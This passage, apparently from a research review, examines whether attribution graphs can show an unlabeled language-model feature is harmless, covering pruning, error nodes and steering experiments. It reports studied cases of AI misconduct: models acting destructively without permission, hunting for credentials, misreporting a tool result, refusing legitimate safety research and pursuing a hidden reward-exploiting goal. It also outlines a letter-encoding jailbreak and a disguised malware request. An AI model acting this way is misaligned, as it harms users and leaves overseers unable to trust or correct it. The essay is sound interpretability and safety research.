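$$\nabla \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(C) \mid C \text{ harmful}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(C) \mid C \text{ harmless}\big]$$

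If the loss is summed over tokens and enough completions are sampled from the model itself, the average difference in attribution estimates how much a feature changes the odds of harm in general, rather than the odds of one particular harmful text.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model that developers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. From 35 pairs of completions, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and tested each by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction as the model generates text. Steering many of these features could make the misaligned model behave better or a separate, aligned model behave worse. On average, these features had larger effects than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models.

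A second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both studies. In steering tests, it produced a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable endorsement. The passages that activate it most are long political arguments, and GPT-5 described them that way. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote incendiary and often violent rhetoric. An auditor who relied on that description of the passages might well have judged the feature benign.

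This target has serious gaps when the aim is to clear a feature:

- It needs harmful completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing picked prompts that produced both kinds, but a prompt that the model always refuses gives the auditor nothing to trace. The auditor could write a harmful answer by hand, but the researchers advise using completions that the model itself sampled, and the identity above holds only for those.
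- The approximation is good only if the gradient stays about the same between the feature's actual value and its average. If some later component has saturated, the gradient can be close to zero even though a large change to the feature would matter a great deal. The feature then looks safer than it is.
- The researchers averaged attribution over the tokens of the prompt. A feature that becomes active only while the model is writing its answer gets no score.

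The gradient alone identifies features that could cause a completion, whether or not they are active, while attribution identifies the features that did cause it. Attribution therefore suits an investigator explaining a bad answer, but an auditor who wants to call a feature benign also has to consider what the feature could cause.

### Targets inside the model

Some hazards may be easier to find inside the model than in its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* introduces *concept-targeted attribution*, which traces back from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. The target is the probe's score at layer $\ell$,

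$$S = \boldsymbol{\theta}^{T}\mathbf{x}_\ell$$

where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the direction that the probe has learned. Everything else in the graph works as before. Suppose the prompt is a harassment report that quotes an insult, and the model harmlessly continues with "removed". A graph traced from "removed" explains that word. A graph traced from a toxicity probe explains how the model detected the insult.

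The two graphs contain quite different features. The researchers built both for each prompt and then ablated features according to which graph they appeared in. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model:

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% | 41.87 | 0% |
| Those only in the probe graph | 41.28 | 0% | 29.84 | 25% |
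| Those only in the token graph | 101.82 | 100% | 41.84 | 100% |
| Those in both graphs | 36.50 | 38% | 2.93 | 67% |

Ablating features absent from the token graph cut the toxicity score by 60%. An auditor who traced back only from the next token would have found no path from any of these features. But in Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the probe-only features left the truthfulness score almost unchanged.

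A model has to represent toxic content to avoid it, so a feature can have a path to a toxicity probe without being dangerous. In the toxicity experiment, removing the probe-only features never changed the next token, but the experiment didn't measure the effect on the rest of the answer.

A probe may also detect something other than the concept it is named for. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably tracks the type of text. A hazard probe could similarly learn the style of the dataset its harmful examples came from.

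An auditor could also trace back from a known hazard feature $f$, using the feature's pre-activation $h_f = \mathbf{w}_f^{T}\mathbf{x}_\ell$ as the target, where $\mathbf{w}_f$ is its encoder vector. This works only if the feature is active when the danger arises. In the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the user hid the dangerous word in the first letters of other words. Haiku assembled it piece by piece, and its features for the separate letters never combined into a representation of the word. Just after Haiku wrote the word, the two most plausible features for harmful requests or refusals were at only about 30% and 10% of their strength on a plain version of the request. An auditor who targeted those features would have seen little danger as the model was starting to comply.

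More activity in a hazard feature doesn't always mean more danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes a feature for unsafe and risky code. In one coding session, an early version of the model was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means instead. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A path into this feature could therefore lead to harm or to a refusal.

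### Effects that pass through generated text

A language model produces one token per forward pass and then reads that token back as part of its input, but an attribution graph covers only one pass. In the graph for a later pass, the tokens the model has already written are embedding nodes, like those of the prompt, and embedding nodes have no incoming edges. If a feature made an early token more likely, and that token led the model into a harmful answer, a trace back from the harmful part stops at the token.

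Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 97% of the time and then refuses. It starts with "Sure" the other 3% of the time, and 80% of those replies are harmful, so the chance of harm is 2.4%. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of "Sure" raises that word's probability to about 7.8% and the chance of harm to about 6.2%. But if the auditor traces back from the most dangerous word, thirty tokens later, "Sure" is already part of the input, so the feature may have no path to that word even though it more than doubled the risk.

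Experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview suggest that real effects can take this route. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, then cut each transcript off just before the action and had the model continue. The model was generally less likely to go ahead if it wrote out its thinking first. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made it think less and act destructively more often, while vectors for negative emotions or for traits such as "cautious" had the opposite effect. Anthropic interprets the vectors as acting mainly by encouraging or discouraging this deliberation. If so, a graph for the destructive command would miss much of their influence, because the thinking, or its absence, would be part of the input.

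Generated text can also activate protective features. In the jailbreak, features related to making the dangerous item became strongly active only after Haiku had restated the request in its own words. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, at ten times its later strength, Haiku could refuse immediately.

Using a completion's log-probability as the target closes part of this gap. The log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a feature that makes an opening "Sure" more likely gets credit through the first term. But features get credit only for their effects on completions the auditor has sampled.

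Sentence-level graphs sound as if they should help too. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use them to check whether the reasoning that a model writes before its answer reflects its actual computation. Tracing every token would cost too much, so they select a few from each sentence. They discard the tokens about which the model was least uncertain. Then they replace each remaining candidate with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and compute

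$$N = \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(g(r), g(r'))\big) + (1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, r)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, r')\big)$$

where $r$ is the original sentence, $r'$ is the rewritten one and $g$ turns a sentence into a vector. The first term measures how much the sentence's meaning changed. The second measures how much the model's predictions about what comes next changed. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

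The rewriting step follows an effect through generated text, but the later graph doesn't. Its output nodes are candidate next tokens, and Shen and colleagues trace it from the last selected token in the sentence. It includes features only at the selected positions, so an unlabeled feature active anywhere else has no node. A model that strongly favors a harmful answer may also assign high probability to its tokens, and the method would then discard the tokens that matter.

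For an audit, the rewriting step is probably more useful than the graph. An auditor could estimate how much each early token changes the chance of a harmful answer, then trace features back from the tokens that change it most. In the example above, the auditor would trace back from "Sure". This method requires sampling many answers for every prompt.

### How audits have used paths

The published audits discussed here start from observed behavior and look for its cause. None of them judged a feature benign on the grounds that no causal path linked it to hazardous outputs.

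Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One feature, which represented the concept of these biases, was active in all 100 short dialogues that the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 when they gave the model the same sentences without the dialogue format. They also found five related features that were harder to interpret from the passages that activated them most, which makes these features similar to the unlabeled ones that worry an auditor.

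One of the biases favored poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. The researchers traced back from "And", the first word of such a rhyme, and found the bias features in the graph. Inhibiting them lowered the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model answered a question about law schools and then told the user to call 911 if they ever saw a crime. In 50 samples, it added this advice 42% of the time and urged the user to vote 56% of the time. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

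A third case shows that a weak path is not enough to clear a feature, because steering features with only a weak path to the output can still change it. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which another of the biases favored. The researchers describe the pathway from the bias features to this answer as quite weak, and features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics contributed more. Yet steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Negative steering is a stronger intervention than switching a feature off, so this doesn't prove that the features' normal activity was decisive.

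Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to showing that a suspicious behavior was benign. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. A first analysis found features related to deception, so the researchers suspected an intentional lie. An attribution graph pointed to a more benign explanation. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and the path from that computation outweighed the path from the tool's result.

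The reassurance came from a path the researchers found. The card describes deception features that became active after the model had written "491". Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so this activity cannot have caused the answer, though it could have affected what the model wrote next. Anthropic concludes that the model then recognized its own report as misleading.

The Mythos Preview card lists gradient attribution as a way researchers sometimes identified causally important features, but it gives no worked example, and its causal evidence comes from steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise used attribution to choose features for further tests. They steered with the top 100 features and drew no conclusion about the safety of the rest.

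Where the cards do argue from absence, they rely on features being inactive. Opus 4.6 refused to help with some legitimate safety research and gave a reason that made little sense, so Anthropic checked whether the reason was a cover story. Its researchers saw no active features for concealment or false excuses at that point, other than those already active on the request itself. An early version of Mythos Preview ran an overly broad database query that returned an answer the model wasn't supposed to see. No concerning features were active as it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident.

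Anthropic reached a different conclusion about a session in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file. A tool that describes activations in words produced descriptions of a possible grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspected that their dictionary was too small to have learned one. This is reasonable given the other evidence, but it weakens the inference about the database query, because a dictionary can just as easily lack a feature for bad intent.

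The closest Lindsey and colleagues come to reasoning from a missing path is in a case about how a model produced an answer, and even there they don't treat the missing path as conclusive. Haiku, asked for the cosine of 23423, claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph and thought the model was guessing, but they noted that their method is incomplete and could have missed one.

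## What pruning thresholds remove

A feature can be missing from an attribution graph because researchers deleted it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read, so researchers *prune* the graph by deleting the nodes and edges with the least influence on the chosen outputs. If an auditor finds no path in a pruned graph, pruning may have removed a weak one.

### The two steps

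Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and edges second:

1. They rank the nodes by influence score and go down the list, adding up the scores, until they reach about 80% of the total. They delete the nodes below that point.
2. They recompute the normalized edge weights among the nodes that are left, and score each edge by its weight times the influence of the node it leads to. They go down the list of edges in the same way and stop at about 98%.

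They call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. A typical graph ends up with about a tenth of its nodes and a five-hundredth of its edges. For one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", they published the graph at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
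|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

*Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence. Going from the first row to the default removes 181 nodes. One of the removed features may have a path to the output in the first graph and none in the second, though the model is the same.

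The 80% is a share of the summed influence scores, not of the output. A node's influence on an output is the chance that a random walk backward from that output passes through the node, with each step chosen in proportion to the edge weights. The sum over all nodes is therefore the average number of nodes on a walk, which is usually more than 1. If it is 1.5, the nodes that make up the last 20% of the sum can lie on as many as 30% of the walks.

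### The toy graph after pruning

In the toy graph, the unlabeled feature $u$ affects the harmful token $H$ through $m$. When both outputs are targets, the known feature $b$ and the error node $e$ account for 98% of the total influence, so pruning removes $m$ and $u$. After pruning, no feature has a path to $H$.

Tracing back from $H$ alone saves $m$ but not $u$:

| Node | Influence on $H$ | Running total, as a share of 1.5 |
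|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| $e$ | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| $b$ | 0.45 | 96.7% |
| $u$ | 0.05 | 100% |

The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published stops before the node that would cross the threshold, so it drops both $b$ and $u$. Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which includes $b$ but not $u$. Their version would keep $u$ only if the threshold were above 96.7%.

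The second pruning step then hides the loss. Before pruning, $b$ supplied 90% of the input to $m$. Once $u$ is removed, the recomputed weights attribute 100% of the input to $b$, so they don't show that $m$ ever had another input.

### Cuts before pruning

Hanna and Ameisen's limit of 7,500 feature nodes applies while the program is still building the graph, so the program must select nodes before it has all the edges. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues describe for long prompts, it starts from the outputs and repeatedly explores the nodes with the highest estimated influence so far, finding the edges that lead into them. It treats unexplored nodes like error nodes, with no inputs, so a feature that acts only through unexplored nodes has an estimated influence of zero.

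The limit can be higher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) set it at 100,000.

### How a removed feature can still matter

In the simplest case, pruning can remove even the main cause of a token that the model almost never produces, because the score weights each output by its probability. Tracing back from that token alone solves this problem, but pruning still removed $u$ when this was done.

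Small effects can also add up. Suppose pruning keeps 100 of a graph's 1,000 nodes, and the other 900 each have about 0.02% of the total influence. Together, those 900 nodes account for 20% of it. Pruning also scores each node separately, so a feature that is active on 20 tokens can lose all 20 of its nodes even if their combined score would have ranked near the top.

Some weak features matter only in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, studied this with cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. In one of their tasks, the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. They ranked features by a gradient estimate of their effect, and then tested features just below the cutoff together with features above it. The *synergy* of two features is their joint effect minus the sum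 of their separate effects:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(f,g) = M(\{f,g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\})$$

Here $M$ measures how much of the model's original behavior the features restore. One feature just below the cutoff responds to words that start with J. It has positive synergy with a feature for given names, and the researchers think it makes the model more confident that a word like "Jacob" is a name. With up to 50 features allowed per prompt, accounting for synergy reduced the divergence from the Llama model's original output from 1.33 to 1.22, a modest gain.

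The same experiments also partly support pruning, because the 100 best features matched the original output about as well as 4,000 active features picked at random. Most active features therefore contribute little to a given task. But even the best 200 restored only 43% of the Llama model's preference for the right name, and 55% of the Gemma model's. The rest depended on something this cutoff had removed.

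Effects can also cancel inside a single edge, because the method takes the absolute value only after adding up all the routes the edge covers. Suppose $u$ is active on an early token and two attention heads carry its output to $m$, one contributing $+2.2$ and the other $-2.0$. The edge is then 0.2, as in the toy graph. On another prompt, the second head may attend elsewhere, leaving an edge of 2.2. The pre-activation of $m$ then doubles from 2.0 to 4.0, and its contribution to the logit of $H$ doubles too. Splitting each edge by attention head, as Kamath and colleagues do, would reveal the two large contributions, but the standard graph contains only their sum.

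Cancellation between paths through *different* features doesn't hide a feature in this way, because the method takes the absolute value of each edge separately. It can hide one from attribution methods that add up signed effects. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component took the value it has on a different prompt. In the open model Pythia-12B, they found two neurons whose direct effects on the output were about 5 and 12 times their total effects, because indirect effects nearly canceled the direct ones. The gradient estimate had ranked these neurons much too low. This kind of cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompts, so averaging over many prompts helps.

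Finally, a feature with a small effect on one prompt may be much more active on another. If $u$ were 20 times as active and nothing else changed, its edge to $m$ would grow from 0.2 to 4.0, and its influence on $H$ from 0.05 to about 0.51.

Real models can behave like this. In the "DAG" acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited a feature that promotes saying an A. A strength of $-1$, which reverses the feature's normal activity, hardly changed the answer, but a strength of $-5$ had a visible effect. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that the effect of amplifying features typically appears suddenly as the strength increases, so a test at low strength can easily miss it.

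Their main experiment also suggests that influence rank is a poor guide to what features can do when amplified. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing a given city, and tried to change the answer to Austin by suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 of 49 states when they chose features by concept, but for only 6 when they chose about 100 features by influence rank, even though the features chosen by rank had more total influence. Many of the top-ranked features probably support answering with *some* capital but do little to determine which one. An auditor therefore can't assume that the top-ranked features are the ones that could change the answer.

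### How much depends on the settings

If small changes in method produce very different circuits, a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, with the same kind of name task. The study searched for a circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, including the size threshold, the evaluation metric, and the ablation method. Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The most common result placed the behavior mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it mainly in the late layers.

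The 4% figure overstates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. By this measure, a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one shares only 1% with it. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits carry information, but not enough for an auditor to rely on a single one.

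The pruning threshold accounted for only 4.1% of the variance in circuit size, while the interaction between the ablation method and the choice of altered prompts accounted for 78.8%. This should partly reassure people who use attribution graphs, which need neither ablations nor altered prompts. The influence scores in these graphs are fixed once the prompt, dictionary and target are chosen.

But testing a circuit still requires choosing an ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in that method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, without gradient approximations, and found that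 they varied a lot between prompts of the same kind. A pruning threshold can then turn small differences in connections' scores into large differences in which connections are kept.

Better methods can reduce this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set and used each to search for a circuit. Its new method found circuits that were more consistent across samples than those from a standard method and reproduced the model's behavior about equally well.

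### Reporting a number instead

A defender of the no-path argument can accept all of this and stop using pruned graphs. Researchers prune so that people can read the graph, but an auditor who asks about one feature needs only its influence score. The auditor can compute that score in the unpruned graph, with $H$ as the only target, and report, for example, that $u$ has an influence of 0.05 on $H$. Other people can then argue about whether 0.05 is small enough, which they can't do if the auditor reports only "no path".

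An auditor who wants to clear many features should add up their scores. The sum is the average number of these features that a backward walk passes through, so the share of walks that pass through at least one can't be larger than the sum. Four hundred features with a score of 0.001 each add up to 0.4, so as many as 40% of walks might pass through at least one of them. An auditor who cleared the features one by one would miss this.

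Building a complete graph mostly takes computing time, because it requires one backward pass for every active feature node, plus a few for the outputs. At 235 features per token, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 235,000 passes, compared with 7,500 under Hanna and Ameisen's limit. Memory is less of a problem if the auditor wants only scores, because a program can work from the last layer to the first, pass each node's influence on to its inputs, and then discard the edges.

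Even an unfinished graph can put an upper limit on a feature's true score. The program computes the fraction of backward walks that end at an unexplored node, and a feature's estimated score can be too low by at most that fraction. If 7% of walks end at unexplored nodes, a feature with an estimated score of 0.01 has a true score of at most 0.08.

Using $H$ as the only target solves the problem of improbable outputs, and the sum includes small additive effects. Synergy is harder to detect because 7,500 nodes form about 28 million pairs, and there are too many larger combinations to test. The score also can't show whether effects cancel within an edge, or what the feature would do if it were more active.

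For higher activity, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a partial check. If $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to a component's activation, and the activation changes by $\delta$, the effect is approximately

$$\Delta \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} Q\,\delta$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Ordinary attribution patching uses only the first term. The second grows with the square of the change, so an estimate that is good for a small increase in activity can be badly wrong for a large one. If the second term is about as large as the first, the estimate is unreliable. Calculating it takes one extra backward pass. The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, so the auditor can't predict it from the component alone. Zhang and Wang left dictionary features to future work, and their error bound for a group of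 components assumes that each one changes separately.

Kramár and colleagues developed a test better suited to an auditor, because its null hypothesis is that a significant effect has been missed. They set aside the nodes that attribution patching ranks highest, such as the top 1,024. Then they repeatedly pick a random subset of all nodes, replace its activations with those from another prompt, and measure the change in the output. For each remaining node, they compare the average change when the subset includes it with the average when it doesn't. They use these differences to test the hypothesis that some remaining node has an effect of at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ for which they can reject this hypothesis at, say, 99% confidence is an upper bound on any single effect that the ranking missed.

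The bound was tested on neurons and attention components rather than dictionary features, and it assumes that effects roughly add up. It also applies to each node separately, so a thousand nodes with effects just below it could still have a large combined effect.

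## Error nodes and the computation the dictionary misses

Even if an auditor skips pruning, the graph has gaps because of its error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder missed. These nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, since they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

In the model itself, the missed part has causes like everything else. With a separate transcoder $T^\ell$ for each layer, the error is

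$$\mathbf{e}^\ell = \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(\mathbf{x}^\ell) - T^\ell(\mathbf{x}^\ell)$$

Both terms depend on $\mathbf{x}^\ell$, the residual stream that the layer reads. Suppose an unlabeled feature $u$ writes to that stream from an earlier layer. When $u$ changes, the missed part of the MLP's output can change too, which can raise or lower the hazard target $H$. The local replacement model, however, adds the error as a constant, so the graph has an edge from the error node to $H$ but none from $u$ to the error node. The graph therefore omits the first half of the model's path from $u$ to $H$.

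### How much is missing

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *replacement score* $R$ is the share of backward random walks from the outputs that end at a token rather than an error node. The *completeness score* $C$ gives partial credit to nodes whose input is only partly explained. $C$ fell as pruning removed more nodes.

$$R = 1 - \sum_{e} I(e), \qquad C = \frac{\sum_t I(t)\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I(t)}$$

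Here $I$ is influence, $e$ runs over the error nodes, $t$ runs over the features and outputs, and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. An output's weight is its probability, scaled so that the output weights sum to 1.

In the toy graph, suppose $u$ and the known feature $b$ get all their input from tokens. With $H$ as the only target, half the walks end at the error node, so $R$ is 0.5. $C$ is 0.75, because the inputs to $m$, $b$ and $u$ are fully accounted for and only $H$ has an error node among its inputs.

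For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the largest cross-layer dictionary had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference, since each extra step is another chance to hit an error node. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If completeness is roughly the chance that a step avoids an error node, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured values.

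The replacement score matters more for a no-path argument, because a single error node can cut a path. A score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. Even that figure may be too optimistic for an auditor, because it describes the model's likely output. The toy graph's replacement score is about 0.74 with both outputs as targets, since the error node contributes less to the refusal token than to $H$, but half of the influence on $H$ is still unexplained.

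Newer open dictionaries have reconstruction errors similar to or larger than those of Ameisen and colleagues (11.5% and 21.7%), though the models and test texts differ. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* reports 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95. Zhuo and colleagues' dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base leaves 27% unexplained, and they report that it produces more complete graphs than rival methods.

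Individual layers differ widely from these averages. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Letting the dictionary shift features toward the difficult layers lowered their error by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Features also tend to be hardest to label in the middle layers, so an auditor can expect many unlabeled features just before or among the largest errors.

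An auditor also cannot infer a graph's scores from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built graphs for 300 conversations with several types of sparse autoencoder. One type reconstructed single-token activations slightly worse than the standard type (an error of 0.167 against 0.162) but had higher completeness and replacement scores. Both scores also rose with the length of the conversation, and the researchers have not established why. A higher score on a longer prompt may therefore not mean that the dictionary captured more of what matters.

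### Unusual prompts

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked the model to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, and disguised the request with jumbled letters and random capitals. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, but the researchers couldn't trace them back to the request because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

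In this case, we can be fairly sure that the graph is missing a path that exists in the model. The model doesn't refuse everything, so something in the disguised words must have led to the refusal. An auditor who looked for paths from the few features active on those words would have found little, and could easily have concluded that those features had nothing to do with how the model handles malware.

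Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the failure, since the prompt is very different from typical ones. Training adjusts a dictionary to reduce its average error on a large sample of text, and features for text that hardly ever appears in the sample barely reduce that average. Der and colleagues demonstrated this by training autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on only the assistant's side of conversations, then testing them on both sides. At layer 21, the error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Autoencoders trained on both sides had an error of only 0.101 on user turns, so user turns are not inherently that much harder.

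Unusual text can also activate more features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model and its autoencoders on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one of the middle layers. They saw the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B. They treat jailbreak prompts as another kind of unusual input, and reconstruction error is often higher on those prompts. Their autoencoders had no limit on the number of active features. A dictionary that fixes this number cannot activate more features for an unusual prompt, so the mismatch would presumably end up in its error nodes.

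This is bad for audits because the prompts that matter most are unusual. Attackers disguise their requests, and a model trained to refuse will rarely give a hazardous answer to an ordinary one. An auditor who reports a replacement score should measure it on the audit's own prompts, since a score from typical web text is weak evidence of the score on those prompts.

### What the errors contain

Reconstruction errors are partly predictable from a model's activations, which gives an auditor reason not to ignore them as meaningless noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied autoencoders for the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map that predicts each error vector from the activation, and tested it on held-out activations. Depending on the autoencoder,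 the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error.

So a good part of the error varies with the residual stream in a simple way. If $M$ is the fitted map, a feature that changes the stream by $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ should change the predictable part of the error by about $M\Delta\mathbf{x}$. A graph that gives error nodes no inputs leaves out this kind of dependence. Transcoder errors may behave somewhat differently, since they are errors in an MLP's output and not in the stream.

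Engels and colleagues also tested whether the errors affect the model's output. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then added back either the part of the error that the linear map predicts or the remainder. Each part recovered a share of the lost performance roughly proportional to its size, so both parts affect the model's predictions.

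Earlier experiments suggest that reconstruction errors lie in directions the model uses. Wes Gurnee found that these errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. Other researchers followed up and found that the gap disappears if the comparison uses the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. Errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as swapping in part of another text's activation.

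A failed experiment with transcoders shows how this could mislead an auditor. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes trying to find the features that determine whether a small Gemma model translates a word into French, German or Spanish. On some prompts, the researchers could ablate essentially all of the most active features without changing the model's answer. They attribute this at least partly to relevant information in the error term. Less active features could also have been enough to produce the answer. Either way, an auditor learns very little from removing one top feature if removing all of them has no effect.

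Some of the error, however, seems not to affect behavior. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* replaced the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons, plus a trained linear correction. This replacement left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Extra terms that improved the reconstruction did not bring the predictions any closer. An error of 20% could therefore contain much less or much more than 20% of what matters for the output, and an auditor can't tell which from its size alone.

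### A conservative bound

An auditor who doesn't know what drives the error nodes can assume the worst, namely that $u$ drives all of those it could possibly affect. Let $D(u)$ be the error nodes in later layers than $u$, at the same or later token positions. The conservative bound on $u$'s influence on $H$ is

$$\text{bound}(u) = B_{Hu} + \sum_{e \in D(u)} B_{He}$$

The first term is the ordinary influence score. The second is the share of backward walks from $H$ that end at an error node downstream of $u$, counted as if each would have continued to $u$. No walk counts twice, because a walk that has reached $u$ can only continue to earlier parts of the network.

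Suppose the error node in the toy graph is downstream of $u$. The score of $u$ is 0.05 and the error node's score is 0.5, so the bound is 0.55. The auditor can then report only that $u$ accounts for between 5% and 55% of the influence on $H$.

For features near the start of the network, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Nearly every error node is downstream of a first-layer feature that is active on the first few tokens, so the feature's bound is close to its own score plus $1 - R$. With a replacement score of 0.61, that sum is at least 0.39, whether the feature is dangerous or a harmless comma feature. To clear such features at a threshold of 0.01, the auditor would need a replacement score of at least 0.99 for $H$.

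The bound is tighter near the end of the network, because fewer error nodes are downstream. A feature in the last MLP layer has no error nodes downstream, so its bound equals its score. The bound can also be useful for clearing many late features at once, since the auditor adds up their scores but counts each downstream error node only once.

Even this rule is conservative only about the source of the existing error. Suppose the dictionary misses a component that would raise $H$, and $u$ keeps that component switched off. The component contributes nothing on this prompt, so neither the error node's edge to $H$ nor the bound includes it. On another prompt where $u$ is inactive, the component could switch on and raise $H$.

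An auditor could make a less pessimistic estimate by assuming that $u$ has the same share in the missed computation as in the computation the dictionary captured. In the toy graph, $u$ supplies 10% of the input to $m$. If it also drove 10% of the error node, its influence on $H$ would be $0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. But the dictionary may have missed that computation because it differs from the rest. Engels and colleagues found that the part of the error their linear map couldn't predict was also harder for a new autoencoder to learn.

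It's better to calculate the missing edges where possible. The auditor has the original MLP as well as the transcoder, and can differentiate both:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{e}^\ell}{\partial a_u} = \left(J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{T}\right)\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}^\ell}{\partial a_u}$$

Here $a_u$ is the activity of $u$, and the two $J$ matrices contain the derivatives of the MLP and the transcoder with respect to their shared input. The result is how fast the error changes as $u$ changes. This rate can be large even where the error is tiny, if the transcoder computes the right output by a different mechanism. The calculation is reliable only for small changes in $u$, because a larger change could push some neuron or feature past its threshold.

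### Whether better dictionaries tighten the bound

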